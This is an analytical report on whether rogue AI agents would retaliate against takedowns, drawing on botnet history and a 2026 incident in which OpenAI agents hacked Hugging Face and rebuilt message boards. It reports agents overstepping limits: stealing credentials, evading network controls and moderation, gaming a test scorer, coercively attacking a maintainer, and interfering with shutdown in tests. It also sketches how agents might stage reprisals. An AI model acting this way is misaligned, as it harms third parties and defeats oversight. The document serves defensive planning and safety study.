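| LockBit, February 2024 | Threat against governments | Governments | No clear campaign followed | Five days, with far fewer affiliates |
| Operation Endgame, from May 2024 | Rebuilding | None | None known | About five months for Bumblebee |
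| Blocking and exposure of Kimwolf, 2025–26 | Insults, floods, threats and swatting | A researcher and a journalist | At least two claimed swattings | Hours after the early blocks |

All five clear reprisals (the first four and Kimwolf) hit private defenders. A volunteer group or a journalist is easier to knock offline than a police force, and the attackers often knew whom to blame. After the police operations, operators made threats, rebuilt or attacked hospitals, though the hospital attacks were profitable anyway. Police can also respond to an attack with arrests, which may have discouraged operators from provoking them. Stewart thought Storm's operators had reason to avoid attention because it would bring more resources against them, which is the same incentive that conditional repression tries to create.

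### Why famous cases exaggerate the rate

Half the rows in the table contain a clear reprisal, but the table is not a representative sample of takedowns, because most of the cases with a reprisal are well known because of it. Few people outside the industry would remember Blue Security if it had quietly lost a few customers, and an operation that removes a botnet without incident gets little coverage beyond a press release.

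Suppose there have been 200 takedowns and 10 of them provoked a reprisal, a rate of 5%. If 90% of the takedowns with reprisals become well known but only 10% of the others do, a researcher who collects the well-known cases will find 9 with reprisals and 19 without. The apparent rate is 32%, more than six times the true one.

The rate of reprisals also depends on what counts as a takedown. Lumen blocked more than 550 servers linked to Aisuru and Kimwolf over four months. Reprisals would be very rare if each block counted as a takedown, but the rate would be 100% if the whole effort against Kimwolf counted as one. The campaign is the better unit for someone planning one against agents, because the agents would probably decide whether to retaliate based on the accumulated pressure.

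The list can also understate retaliation. A university that loses its connection for an afternoon may never learn why, and a company that abandons a takedown after a private threat has little reason to publicise it. Attackers may also retaliate months later through an affiliate whose motive nobody can establish, as may have happened with ALPHV. There are probably fewer of these hidden cases than uneventful takedowns missing from the list, but no one has counted either.

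To estimate reliably how often takedowns provoke reprisals, researchers would need a list of takedowns chosen without regard to what followed, such as every botnet seizure that courts in several countries authorised over ten years. They would then have to check whether the criminals in each case attacked the defenders or changed their choice of victims. Even if 20 takedowns in a row provoked nothing, the true rate of reprisals could still be as high as about 14%, since a rate that high would produce 20 takedowns without reprisals about one time in 20. Researchers would also learn little about severity from an average rate. Most known reprisals did damage that lasted hours or days, while the Change Healthcare attack, if it counts as a reprisal, did more damage than the others combined.

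### Where the comparison fails

Human operators can go to prison, whereas an agent that faces deletion anyway has no comparable freedom to protect. The man accused of running Kimwolf faces up to ten years in the United States. Others have negotiated lighter sentences, including Mirai's three creators, who avoided prison by helping the FBI with other cases. Many ransomware criminals live in Russia, out of reach of Western police, but even they risk losing the ability to travel or spend their money abroad.

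Human criminals can also retire. ALPHV's core team kept $22 million and disappeared. Groups under pressure have often closed one brand and reopened under another a few months later, and some of ALPHV's recruits came from the team that had run DarkSide, the group behind the 2021 shutdown of the Colonial fuel pipeline. An agent that earns money to run more copies of itself may never have enough to stop, and it cannot take its earnings and live quietly somewhere else.

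Not all the differences make agents more dangerous. Several of the people behind the worst harassment were teenagers or young men who taunted their opponents in public. Formosa interpreted Kimwolf's insults as a sign that its operators were after money and had no government behind them, but pride seems to have been a motive too. An agent would have no reputation among friends to defend, though it might act as if it did if it had learned to imitate people who do.

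An agent could respond faster and more flexibly than either a botnet or its operator. Storm's program reacted within seconds but did the same thing every time. Dort could choose a victim and find a home address, but this took hours. A capable agent could study a takedown as it happened, work out which company was cancelling its accounts and write a different attack for each defender, without waiting for a person to notice the takedown.

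## What AI agents have done when blocked or shut down

Direct evidence of how AI agents react when someone stops them is scarce, and most of it comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Over about two weeks, staff at the two companies took away the agents' tools, then their stolen access, and finally their ability to run. There is some record of what the agents did after each step.

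Two accounts cover it in detail. OpenAI published a technical report with a timeline of the main events. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' messages and recorded reasoning, and they describe their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both of which study risks from AI.

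### How the agents came to work together

Most of the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent has to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Many of the tasks may be impossible, and 198 of the 898 had not been solved by any model in OpenAI's own runs.

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. But the agents shared Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. In May, some agents in training began using it to leave notes for one another. The first note asked for a missing file. By 26 June, agents had gained administrator control of the service. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test.

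### The shutdown of 5 July

The agents' heavy use crashed the service late on 4 July. The next day, OpenAI's staff took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. On 6 July they replaced the service with a fresh copy, which erased the messages. They also blocked the route the agents had used to gain control. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new copy failed that afternoon.

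OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Early on 8 July, agents reached the internet again. By 16:01 UTC, about 63 hours after the replacement service came online, they had started a new message board using a different method. A second board, started that night, became the main one, and more than 50 agents were using it within a few hours. About 1,200 agents eventually sent over 70,000 messages and files through it, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

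Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that built the new boards came from runs that started after the wipe, so although this looks like reconstitution, these agents had not survived the shutdown. One agent founded the main board because it had concluded that its task was impossible and wanted help. It did not know about the board that other agents had started hours earlier.

According to OpenAI, the research model behind most of the new agents' activity had trained while the earlier message board existed. Improvised communication had sometimes earned agents a reward during training, which made later versions of the model more likely to try it. Staff had removed the messages, the credentials and the known flaw, but the tendency remained in the model's weights. Deleting every running copy of a rogue agent could fail for the same reason if someone later starts the same model under similar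 conditions.

### The lockout at Hugging Face

The agents got into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. By the next day, they had administrator-level access to a cluster of its computers, and on 13 July they modified one of its private code repositories. They could have caused considerable damage before anyone tried to remove them. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. One agent noticed that a stolen credential would let it restart or delete running servers. It decided against doing so because of the ethical risk, but kept using its other stolen access.

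At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including several of the attack's main coordinators. By then, all 11 agents that Wijk and colleagues list as the most important coordinators had stopped. Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many agents stopped together, but think that some outside process killed them. The event resembled a deliberate attempt to remove the attack's leaders, though nobody is known to have intended one. The agents' activity did not surge afterwards. Hugging Face's staff reconstructed 7,677 actions on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. By 13 July, another agent had become an important coordinator. The decline does not prove that losing the coordinators weakened the attack, because many ordinary agents also stopped and the survivors had found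 little that helped them with their tasks.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff then set out to remove the agents by closing the flaws they had used, revoking stolen credentials and rebuilding the affected machines. Staff also had the agents locked out of their base, a customer's machine at the cloud company Modal. The agents' last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after Hugging Face had cut their network access.

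Wijk and colleagues give the reasoning of three agents that lost access. One considered getting a new credential but decided to wait. Another guessed that the service was overloaded or under maintenance and planned to wait until it recovered. The third posted on the message board that a credential had stopped working, so that other agents would not waste time on it. None is quoted as blaming Hugging Face's staff or proposing to do anything to them.

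Agents broke back into OpenAI's package service that day and regained administrator control, but probably not in response to the lockout. They had prepared the attack by 03:06 and carried it out at 08:46, more than five hours before their last action at Hugging Face. Some credentials may have stopped working earlier in the day, but attacking OpenAI's service would have been an unlikely way to retaliate against Hugging Face.

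### Inside OpenAI from 13 to 20 July

Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to study events only up to 13 July, so information about what happened next comes mainly from OpenAI. Its timeline has no entries between the morning of 13 July and 19 July. Some agents were still active, though. Wijk and colleagues noticed that a later group rediscovered the message board and copied a method of signing messages that the first group had invented.

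On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the package service. They could do this without any contact with the earlier agents, and without knowing that anyone had tried to remove those agents.

Agents also read 956 stored secrets that day, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. A limited attack that disabled such a tool could help an agent facing shutdown survive. The tool had raised an alarm at 12:03, and the agents had its credentials by 14:43. But OpenAI does not report that the agents knew about the alarm or tried to disable the tool, and they seem to have collected its credentials along with everything else they could read. An agent captured the flag for its assigned challenge at 17:34, and staff began stopping the tests three minutes later.

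Early on 20 July, the staff deleted 22 administrator accounts agents had created and disabled 311 repositories agents had used for messages. They then blocked the test from running and removed the package service from the research environment. By 23 July, they believed they had shut down every job that used the research model's family, but on 29 July they had to shut down one more version they had missed. The company had trouble making a complete list of the agents even on its own computers.

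OpenAI reports no counterattack, but the agents had little chance to make one. They ran on OpenAI's computers, so its staff could stop them without help from a cloud company or a court. OpenAI does not report that any agent had copied the model's weights elsewhere. Once stopped, agents that wanted to retaliate would have looked much the same as agents that didn't care, so the lack of a response after 20 July is weak evidence that such agents would show restraint.

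The week before the shutdown is more informative. From 13 to 19 July, Hugging Face had locked the agents out, but nobody had shut down the research model. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI discovered its role only on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Some agents may still have had the means to try to punish Hugging Face during that week, but OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. However, many of the agents that had taken part were no longer running by then, and later ones may not have known about the lockout.

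### Whether any step was retaliation

| Date in July 2026 | What stopped the agents | What agents did next | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 | OpenAI took the package service offline and erased the messages | New runs built another message board by 8 July | Reconstitution by newly started agents |
| 9 | Network controls refused an agent access to the internet | It got around the controls | Working around an obstacle |
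| 12 | Many runs ended at once, for unknown reasons | Activity fell, and another agent was coordinating by the next day | Partial recovery |
| 13 | Hugging Face revoked credentials and cut access | Some waited, and one warned the others | No known retaliation |
| 19–20 | OpenAI stopped the tests and deleted the agents' accounts | Nothing known | Little opportunity to respond |

None of these steps looks like retaliation. After each obstacle, the agents either looked for another route to the same goal or stopped. Some of the new routes harmed other organisations, but the agents chose them because they seemed useful. There is no sign that they wanted to make anyone regret blocking them.

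These events are still a poor test of what agents would do in a takedown, because the agents involved may not have realised that anyone was removing them. The agent that mistook its lockout for maintenance had no reason to attack Hugging Face. A rogue agent that read news of a campaign against it, or saw its copies disappear one by one, would have much better evidence that someone was trying to remove it.

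Wijk and colleagues also did not set out to look for retaliation. They examined motives, collaboration and concealment, and their agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. They had to rely heavily on AI to read roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. They warn that it made mistakes and might have described the agents' behaviour too charitably. It would probably have detected a sustained campaign against Hugging Face's staff, but it could have missed a single spiteful act.

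### What the agents wanted

The agents' motive helps explain why they gave up on Hugging Face. Many of them had impossible tasks, so they looked for a way to get the test's automatic scorer to pass them anyway. They soon worked out how to produce the correct flags, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI was not using the check they feared, so they could have passed by just submitting the flags.

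Researchers used an AI classifier to identify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. It classified 97 as seeking access to the scorer or information about it. This was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 mainly sought solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The categories overlap and the researchers did not check them closely, but they did not list harming Hugging Face among the motives.

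These agents were trying to complete a task, which gave them little reason to take revenge. Once Hugging Face was closed to them, attacking it further would not have helped them pass the test. But an agent with the same motive could be dangerous during a takedown if attacking the defenders would give it time to finish. The agents in this incident kept going even when they recognised that they were acting outside their instructions. One of them concluded, "We should continue," reasoning that its task was impossible and its peers were already attacking.

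The agents also gave little thought to people. The researchers found between three and six agents that considered telling a human about the hacking, and none did. Agents often planned how to get past automatic security checks but rarely discussed hiding from human investigators. An agent that barely considers its human opponents is unlikely to threaten them, although it could still hurt them by accident.

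Agents sometimes restrained each other on the message board. One agent with access to an email account considered writing to a researcher to ask for a private dataset. It asked the others first, and it dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it because it would mean deceiving a real person from a hacked machine. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and went ahead when nobody replied. Closing the board would also have removed these informal limits.

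### Agents that risked their own runs

Some of the agents' experiments could help the group only by putting the agent that ran them at risk. For example, several agents agreed to try to disable their own target programs to find out whether an easier version would load instead. If the experiment failed, the agent would almost certainly fail its task, an outcome the agents called "permadeath".

Coordinators looked for volunteers with little to lose. An agent called PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters, which approached agents that were running out of computing budget or had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag. One recruiter told an agent that it would lose nothing by going ahead and the results could "save hundreds". The agent had promised to help but then tried to delay for two hours. Its reasoning suggests it eventually agreed. Another agent still had a very large budget, but the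 others persuaded it to end its run early. It concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

This is close to the reasoning behind a last-resort strike. It also suggests how rogue agents might choose which of them attack. A coordinator could keep its safest copies hidden and ask the copies that defenders were about to delete to do something destructive. As far as anyone has reported, no agent in the incident proposed this, and agreeing to fail a test is much less serious than agreeing to black out a city.

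The agents did not always put the group first. One agent invented a type of program that would keep running after an agent submitted its answer and report back on the scorer. When its own turn came, it judged that a more ambitious version had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of ruining its task, so it deleted the program. After another agent apparently destroyed its own run in an experiment, the others told everyone not to repeat the experiment.

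Other agents did use those programs, and a few of the programs sent information back after the agent that had set them up was gone. The programs didn't harm defenders, but agents could set up an automatic reprisal in much the same way, with the same risk of false alarms. Several early programs went off by mistake because the agents had triggered them during setup, and the agents had to apologise to the board.

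### Moderators and a software registry

In September 2026, two more cases involving OpenAI's agents became public. Townsend (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website*, reports that agents made 15,000 to 18,000 edits to a small German wiki over three months and fought a moderator's attempts to remove their posts. Agents also impersonated an administrator on the same wiki.

The agents resisted removal, apparently by evading moderation so that they could keep using the site. This is a form of reconstitution, and it can exhaust a volunteer who has to clean up the site by hand. It would have become retaliation if the agents had, for example, erased the moderator's own articles in response to the deletions.

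The other case began on 11 May, when agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to RubyGems, a public software registry. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems*, attribute the packages to OpenAI's internal agents. They found that the agents tried to steal users' access keys and were still using the registry in June. The researchers worked only from the packages and could not see the agents' reasoning, so they cannot tell how the agents understood any obstacle they met. Nothing in the packages is known to have been a reprisal.

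By early December, no later cases of agents attacking people for blocking them had become public. Companies may have kept some cases private, since outsiders took about four months to publicise the attack on RubyGems.

### An attack on a maintainer

The clearest example of an agent turning on someone who blocked it is from February 2026, and it involved neither hacking nor a takedown. The volunteer maintainers of Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, had received many poor AI-written contributions, so they required a person who understood the code to take responsibility for each new one. When an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change, the maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected it.

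The agent responded by writing and publishing an article that attacked Shambaugh's character. It had looked through his past contributions, and it accused him of prejudice and of protecting his own position. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), Shambaugh describes the article as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. The agent later published an apology.

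If Shambaugh is right about the purpose, the article was coercive, because the project could still have accepted the code and public pressure might have changed his mind. The agent may also have been imitating people who complain online when they feel a software project has treated them unfairly, since language models are trained on many such complaints. The article did not clearly demand anything in exchange for stopping, so it resembles an angry blog post more than extortion.

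The agent's anonymous operator later contacted Shambaugh and described the project as a social experiment. The operator said they had not told the agent to attack him and had not read the article before it appeared. They usually gave the agent only short replies, and when it reported the negative reaction, they told it to act more professionally. But its instructions also included a personality description, with directions to hold strong opinions and not to "stand down" when it believed it was right. The operator left it running for several days after the article appeared.

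If this account is true, nobody ordered the attack, but a person had made the agent more combative. The operator had an obvious reason to play down their part, and outsiders could not fully check the story. Many rogue agents could have instructions from someone who wanted them to be stubborn or aggressive. Anyone planning a takedown could underestimate how these agents would react if they tested the underlying model without those instructions.

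The agent harmed only one man's reputation, and it was not facing deletion. But it identified the person in its way, gathered information about him and chose to attack him personally without anyone asking it to. An agent facing removal might do the same to an engineer named on a notice closing its account. Even an agent with no access to infrastructure could do this, because publishing takes little effort.

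### The AI Security Institute's tests

The matplotlib case is a single anecdote, so it cannot show how often agents behave this way. In a set of cyber tests in 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found 19 out-of-scope actions by its agents across 122 runs. These occurred in 10 of the runs, or about 8%.

The actions were concentrated in fewer runs than chance would suggest, since 19 actions spread at random across 122 runs would have affected about 18 of them. Agents that broke one limit may have become more willing to break another, or some tasks may have tempted agents more. In either case, a defender who sees an agent break one limit should expect it to break more.

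Some of the conduct was directed at a maintainer who had refused an agent's code, so the tests are relevant to how agents treat people who block them. The fake profiles that the Institute found are better described as attempts to get around the refusal than as revenge for it. An agent that invents a second contributor to get the same code accepted is still trying to finish its job. It would be taking revenge if it harmed the maintainer after the code had become useless.

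The 8% figure covers every kind of out-of-scope action, whether or not anyone had blocked the agent, so it doesn't estimate how often a takedown would provoke an attack. The Institute was testing what agents could do in cyber operations, not how they would respond to eradication. The figure is imprecise even as a measure of misconduct. If the runs were independent, 10 in 122 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 15%.

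Researchers have also threatened models more directly in staged scenarios, and some models blackmailed fictional staff or interfered with a shutdown. Models can therefore be willing to coerce people under pressure, but these experiments don't measure how often they would do so outside a test.

### Crisis simulations

Researchers have also run games in which language models lead imaginary countries through international crises. These games can show what models do when they are losing or running out of time, as agents would be in a takedown.

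In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran simulations in which each of five language models played eight countries. The models tended to build up arms and escalate in ways that were hard to predict, even when the scenario began without a conflict. In rare cases, they used nuclear weapons. The models are long out of date, and one of the most aggressive was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or behave safely.

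Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more demanding version in 2026, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, they assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

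At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games. No model surrendered or made a concession, even when losing badly. At most, models temporarily reduced the level of violence. Nuclear threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to comply. These results could give a planner reason to doubt that a losing model would give up quietly or that threats would make it more cautious.

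GPT-5.2 was restrained and never won in games with no fixed end. In games with a known final turn, it won three-quarters of the time, partly by escalating sharply as the end approached. That figure is imprecise because there were so few games, but the change suggests that a model that seems passive in an open-ended test may behave differently when it has only a few moves left.

This fits the idea that agents with no future have less reason to hold back. But a fixed ending also changes the sensible strategy in a game, because any territory still lost on the last turn is lost for good. GPT-5.2 may have responded correctly to the rules without any concern for its own survival.

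A nuclear game is weak evidence of how rogue agents would respond to takedowns. The models were playing leaders, and losing did not threaten their own weights or processes. The game gave them nuclear weapons and a list of ways to use them, whereas a rogue agent would first have to find something it could attack. The models may also have copied the dramatic crises in the novels and histories they were trained on. Most importantly, a country cannot leave its territory, so the players had no equivalent of moving to another server or lying dormant for a month.

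A better experiment would give agents a task on a simulated network, let them discover that defenders were removing their copies, and allow them to hide, surrender or attack. Researchers could vary how many hiding places remained and how much warning the agents had. They would also need to check whether the agents had guessed that the network was a simulation, because an agent that has guessed this may behave better or more theatrically than it would during a real takedown.

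## Choosing how to run a takedown so that it provokes less

Whatever kind of agents they face, defenders can choose when to act, which agents to remove first and what to tell them. Each choice can make retaliation more or less worthwhile for the agents. No record of past takedowns shows which choices work best against rogue agents, so invented numbers are useful mainly for finding out which assumptions matter.

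### Protecting likely targets first

Protecting the likely victims reduces the damage from a reprisal whatever its motive, including revenge. Suppose a takedown carries a 5% chance of a $1 billion attack on hospitals, and tested backups and paper procedures would limit the damage to $400 million. These preparations would reduce the expected damage by $30 million. If the agents do $4 million of harm each day the defenders wait, it is worth delaying the takedown by up to about a week to prepare. Preparation also weakens the agents' threats, because they can do less damage.

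Moving at once makes more sense when the agents are spreading quickly or have not yet reached anything dangerous. If 50 agents are mining cryptocurrency on a marketing firm's servers, a week's delay mostly gives them time to get into more dangerous systems. An agent may also strike first if it sees preparations and concludes that a takedown is coming.

Defenders can reduce that risk by starting with measures that have another obvious explanation, such as a routine test of backups. But changing a hospital's passwords cuts off the agents' access, which makes it the first step of the takedown, so it should wait until the hospital can run without its network for a few days.

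The defenders are also likely targets. Their plans should protect the logs they use to trace intrusions, provide a communication channel the agents cannot read, and keep staff safe. Given the Kimwolf operator's hoax calls, for example, it would be sensible to warn local police that someone may falsely report a shooting at an engineer's home.

### Announcing the takedown or keeping it secret

A surprise takedown gives agents less time to use the access they have. An agent that loses all its credentials within a minute may never realise that anyone meant to remove it. For example, one of the agents locked out of Hugging Face guessed that the service was under maintenance.

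But secrets are hard to keep. If 40 organisations take part and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking the date, the chance of at least one leak is 33%. Secrecy also makes it harder to warn bystanders. A water company that doesn't know about the takedown can't put extra staff on duty that night.

Police in Rio de Janeiro announced each occupation in advance, which seemed to work. But a gang that left still lost its territory, whereas an agent with a week's notice can copy itself abroad and lose almost nothing. Advance notice therefore makes sense mainly when agents are somewhere they could do serious harm, such as a hospital network, and defenders would be glad to see them flee.

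Defenders can also publish their rules without revealing the date of the takedown. They might say months in advance that they will concentrate on agents that attack hospitals or utilities, and that they will store agents that surrender instead of deleting them. On the day, they should repeat these terms wherever surviving agents, including copies that have lost contact with the others, might see them.

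### Removing agents together or in waves

A takedown in waves lets defenders test their methods on a few agents, correct mistakes and stop if something goes wrong. But each wave also warns the survivors and gives them another chance to retaliate. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that both humans and AIs have reason to avoid partial attacks, because an opponent that survives can regroup and counterattack. However, removing every agent at once puts them all in a desperate position at the same time, and a flaw in the method affects the whole operation.

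Suppose defenders can choose between five waves, each with a 2% chance of provoking a reprisal, and one simultaneous action with a 6% chance. The five waves together have a 10% chance of leaving some agents alive, and the simultaneous action has a 20% chance. Surviving agents would do the defenders 100 units of harm, and a reprisal would do *R* units.

| | Five waves | One simultaneous action |
|---|---|---|
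| Chance of a reprisal | 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6% | 6% |
| Chance that agents survive | 10% | 20% |
| Expected cost | 10 + 0.096*R* | 20 + 0.06*R* |

Waves do less expected harm than the simultaneous action until *R* reaches about 277. Below that, the 3.6 percentage points they add to the risk of reprisal matter less than the 10 points they cut from the risk of leaving survivors. If a reprisal is no worse than leaving survivors, so that *R* is 100, the expected harm is 19.6 for waves and 26 for the simultaneous action. If a reprisal is ten times worse, so that *R* is 1,000, the expected harm is 106 for waves and 80 for the simultaneous action.

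The threshold moves a long way when the assumptions change.

| Change to the example | Waves are better until a reprisal costs |
|---|---|
| None | 277 |
| Each wave carries a 1% risk | No limit: waves are always better |
| Each wave carries a 3% risk | 123 |
| The risk rises from 2% in the first wave to 6% in the fifth | 80 |
| Waves leave survivors 15% of the time | 139 |
| Survivors cost 200 | 554 |
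| The simultaneous action carries an 8% risk | 622 |
| A reprisal to the simultaneous action does half as much damage | 151 |

The result depends most on the risk per wave. Raising that risk from 2% to 3% more than halves the threshold, and if it is below about 1.2%, waves are better however bad a reprisal would be. Nobody can estimate the risk to within a percentage point, so a planner should not rely on the figure of 277. The calculation is more useful for deciding what to investigate, such as whether the agents would notice the first wave and whether they could move before the second.

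The example also assumes that the risk in each wave is independent of the others. If the 2% instead reflects doubt about whether these agents would retaliate at all, those that would retaliate would probably do so in the first wave, and the total risk might stay close to 2%. A first wave without retaliation would then be evidence that later waves won't provoke it either. It would be much weaker evidence against last-resort strikes, because agents may not be cornered until the fourth or fifth wave, when few hiding places are left.

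Defenders can combine the two methods. They could spend the first few minutes cutting off every agent with access to a hospital or utility, then remove the others in waves over the following weeks. This would limit what any survivor could do in reprisal, but the defenders would need to know which agents have dangerous access.

### Treating quiet agents differently

Lessing's evidence from Latin America suggests that conditional repression, which reserves the harshest measures for violent groups, reduces attacks on the state. Defenders of computer networks could similarly hunt violent agents across every provider and leave quiet ones to the providers' ordinary fraud checks.

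The policy does not require anyone to let quiet agents stay. Companies would still close fraudulent accounts, and victims would still rebuild their machines. But defenders would search harder for the remaining copies of a violent agent than for those of a quiet one. For example, a quiet agent might face a 20% chance of removal each month and a violent one 80%, so violence would add 60 percentage points to an agent's monthly risk of removal.

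That gap shrinks quickly if defenders blame the wrong agents. If they classify each agent correctly only 70% of the time, a violent agent faces a 62% risk and a quiet one 38%, a difference of 24 points. The policy also works only if agents know about it and believe it. Publishing examples of attacks and the response to each might help, but it would not change the behaviour of an agent that never reads them.

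Quiet agents may only be waiting to act. A dormant copy that controls a power company's switches may be more dangerous than an active one that floods websites with traffic. Defenders should therefore judge agents by their access as well as their conduct, and remove the copy at the power company even if it has never done anything.

### What defenders could offer

Quiet agents may still end up being removed, even if they are treated more gently. An agent facing removal needs a better alternative than attacking, and threats cannot provide one. Salib and Goldstein point out that penalties add no deterrence when AIs already expect humans to turn them off, because humans have nothing worse to threaten.

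Even a modest offer can change an agent's decision. The cornered agent from the earlier example values striking at 5, before subtracting the downsides, and hiding at 2, on a scale where certain survival is worth 100. If it values being stored at 10, and the defenders store only agents that surrender, it should surrender as long as it thinks they are more than 50% likely to keep their promise.

In 2025, Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris described a fuller bargain in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*. A schemer is an AI that secretly works against its developer while appearing to cooperate. Under this deal, the developer would donate money to a foundation that represents the AI's interests. In return, the AI would reveal that it was misaligned, stop sabotaging research and report any security flaws it knew about. Most of the money would stay invested until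 people had better tools to check whether the AI had kept its side.

The proposal is for AIs still inside a company that have at most about a 1% chance of gaining lasting control over the future. Redwood Research expects a more powerful AI to ignore such offers and try to take over. A rogue agent with many hiding places would likewise have little reason to accept one. A cornered agent has worse alternatives, so an offer is more likely to work late in a takedown, although by then the defenders may see less need to make one.

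What an agent would accept depends on its goal. An agent with a job due tonight has no use for money that a foundation will release in ten years. OpenAI's agents were mostly trying to get a pass from an automatic scorer, which OpenAI could easily have given them. But if that pass had been used as a reward in training, later versions of the model might have learned that breaking into other companies gets rewarded.

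### Keeping the weights of retired models

At least one developer has promised to keep its models' weights after retiring them. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says the company will do this for every model it releases publicly, and for models it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. The company will also interview models before retiring them and record their preferences, but it does not promise to act on those preferences.

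One reason was safety. In tests with fictional scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to respond. Anthropic hopes that models will be less likely to do so if retirement is less final, and it also trains them to react better.

The more a cornered agent values having its weights stored, the more a guarantee of storage would reduce its incentive to strike. In the example above, suppose the developer stores the weights whatever the agent does. If the agent values this at 10, the value of striking rises to 14.5 and that of hiding to 11.8, so the advantage of striking falls only from 3 to 2.7. If the agent values storage at 90, almost as much as its own survival, the advantage falls to 0.3, and even a small additional drawback to striking would make hiding the better choice.

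An unconditional promise to keep an agent's weights can therefore make removal less threatening, but it gives the agent no extra reason to surrender, because the company will keep the weights either way. The company could still offer to keep the agent's own files and records as a reward. The commitment also doesn't mention escaped copies, and it doesn't bind a cloud company or police force that deletes one.

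### Whether trade could keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein go much further and propose giving capable AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. They start from a game in which humans and AIs can each attack the other side or leave it alone. Shutting down or retraining an AI counts as an attack, so a takedown does too.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
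| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs get 5,000, humans get 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs get 0, humans get 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000, although peace would have given them 3,000.

The obvious remedy is a right not to be shut down. In Salib and Goldstein's version, humans still make the AIs work for them but treat them better, so that AIs get a payoff of 1,500 for obeying and humans get 3,500. AIs then prefer obeying to a war, which would give them 1,000. But the arrangement fails if a successful one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, because that is too little to give AIs more than 1,000 and humans more than the 3,000 they would get from leaving AIs alone. AIs would also have trouble trusting this right, because humans would gain by withdrawing it later.

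Contracts work differently because both sides gain from each exchange. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each has earned more than the 5,000 it could get from a successful attack. Each side then has its own reason to keep the peace, as long as it expects the other to do the same. If either side expects an attack, its best choice is still to attack first.

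The model leaves out the chance that trade will end early. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future gains would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. However, if an AI faces a constant risk *q* of removal before each new exchange, its expected earnings from trade can never exceed 3/*q*. At a risk of 1%, the limit is 300. Trade beats an attack worth 5,000 only if the risk is below 0.06%. The payoffs are invented, so these thresholds are only illustrative, but they show why trade offers little to an agent in the middle of a takedown. Trade could do more to keep agents from going rogue in the first place, if they expected to deal with people for a long time.

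### Why strong defenders struggle to reassure

Any offer depends on whether the agents believe it, and offers from a powerful party can be harder to believe. Pauly (2025) finds in *The Art of Coercion* that strong states succeed in coercing others only about a third of the time. He argues that this is because their targets often expect to suffer even if they comply.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), tested this idea on 1,028 Americans. Participants read about an imaginary 2025 crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. Some read that China was the stronger military power in the region, and others that the United States was. Some also read that China had kept an earlier deal with Vietnam, and others that it had pressed Vietnam for more.

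When China was stronger, participants found its threat more believable but were less confident that it would leave American forces alone if the United States gave in. The first effect was about twice as large, so participants were less willing to resist a stronger China. When China had kept its deal with Vietnam, participants found its assurance more believable without finding its threat any less believable, and they were about 13% less willing to resist.

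An experiment on people imagining an international crisis cannot show how an AI agent would react, but companies trying to remove rogue agents face a similar problem. If they can delete every copy of an agent, they can also delete one that has just surrendered. They may therefore gain more by showing that they have kept earlier promises than by showing how many agents they can remove.

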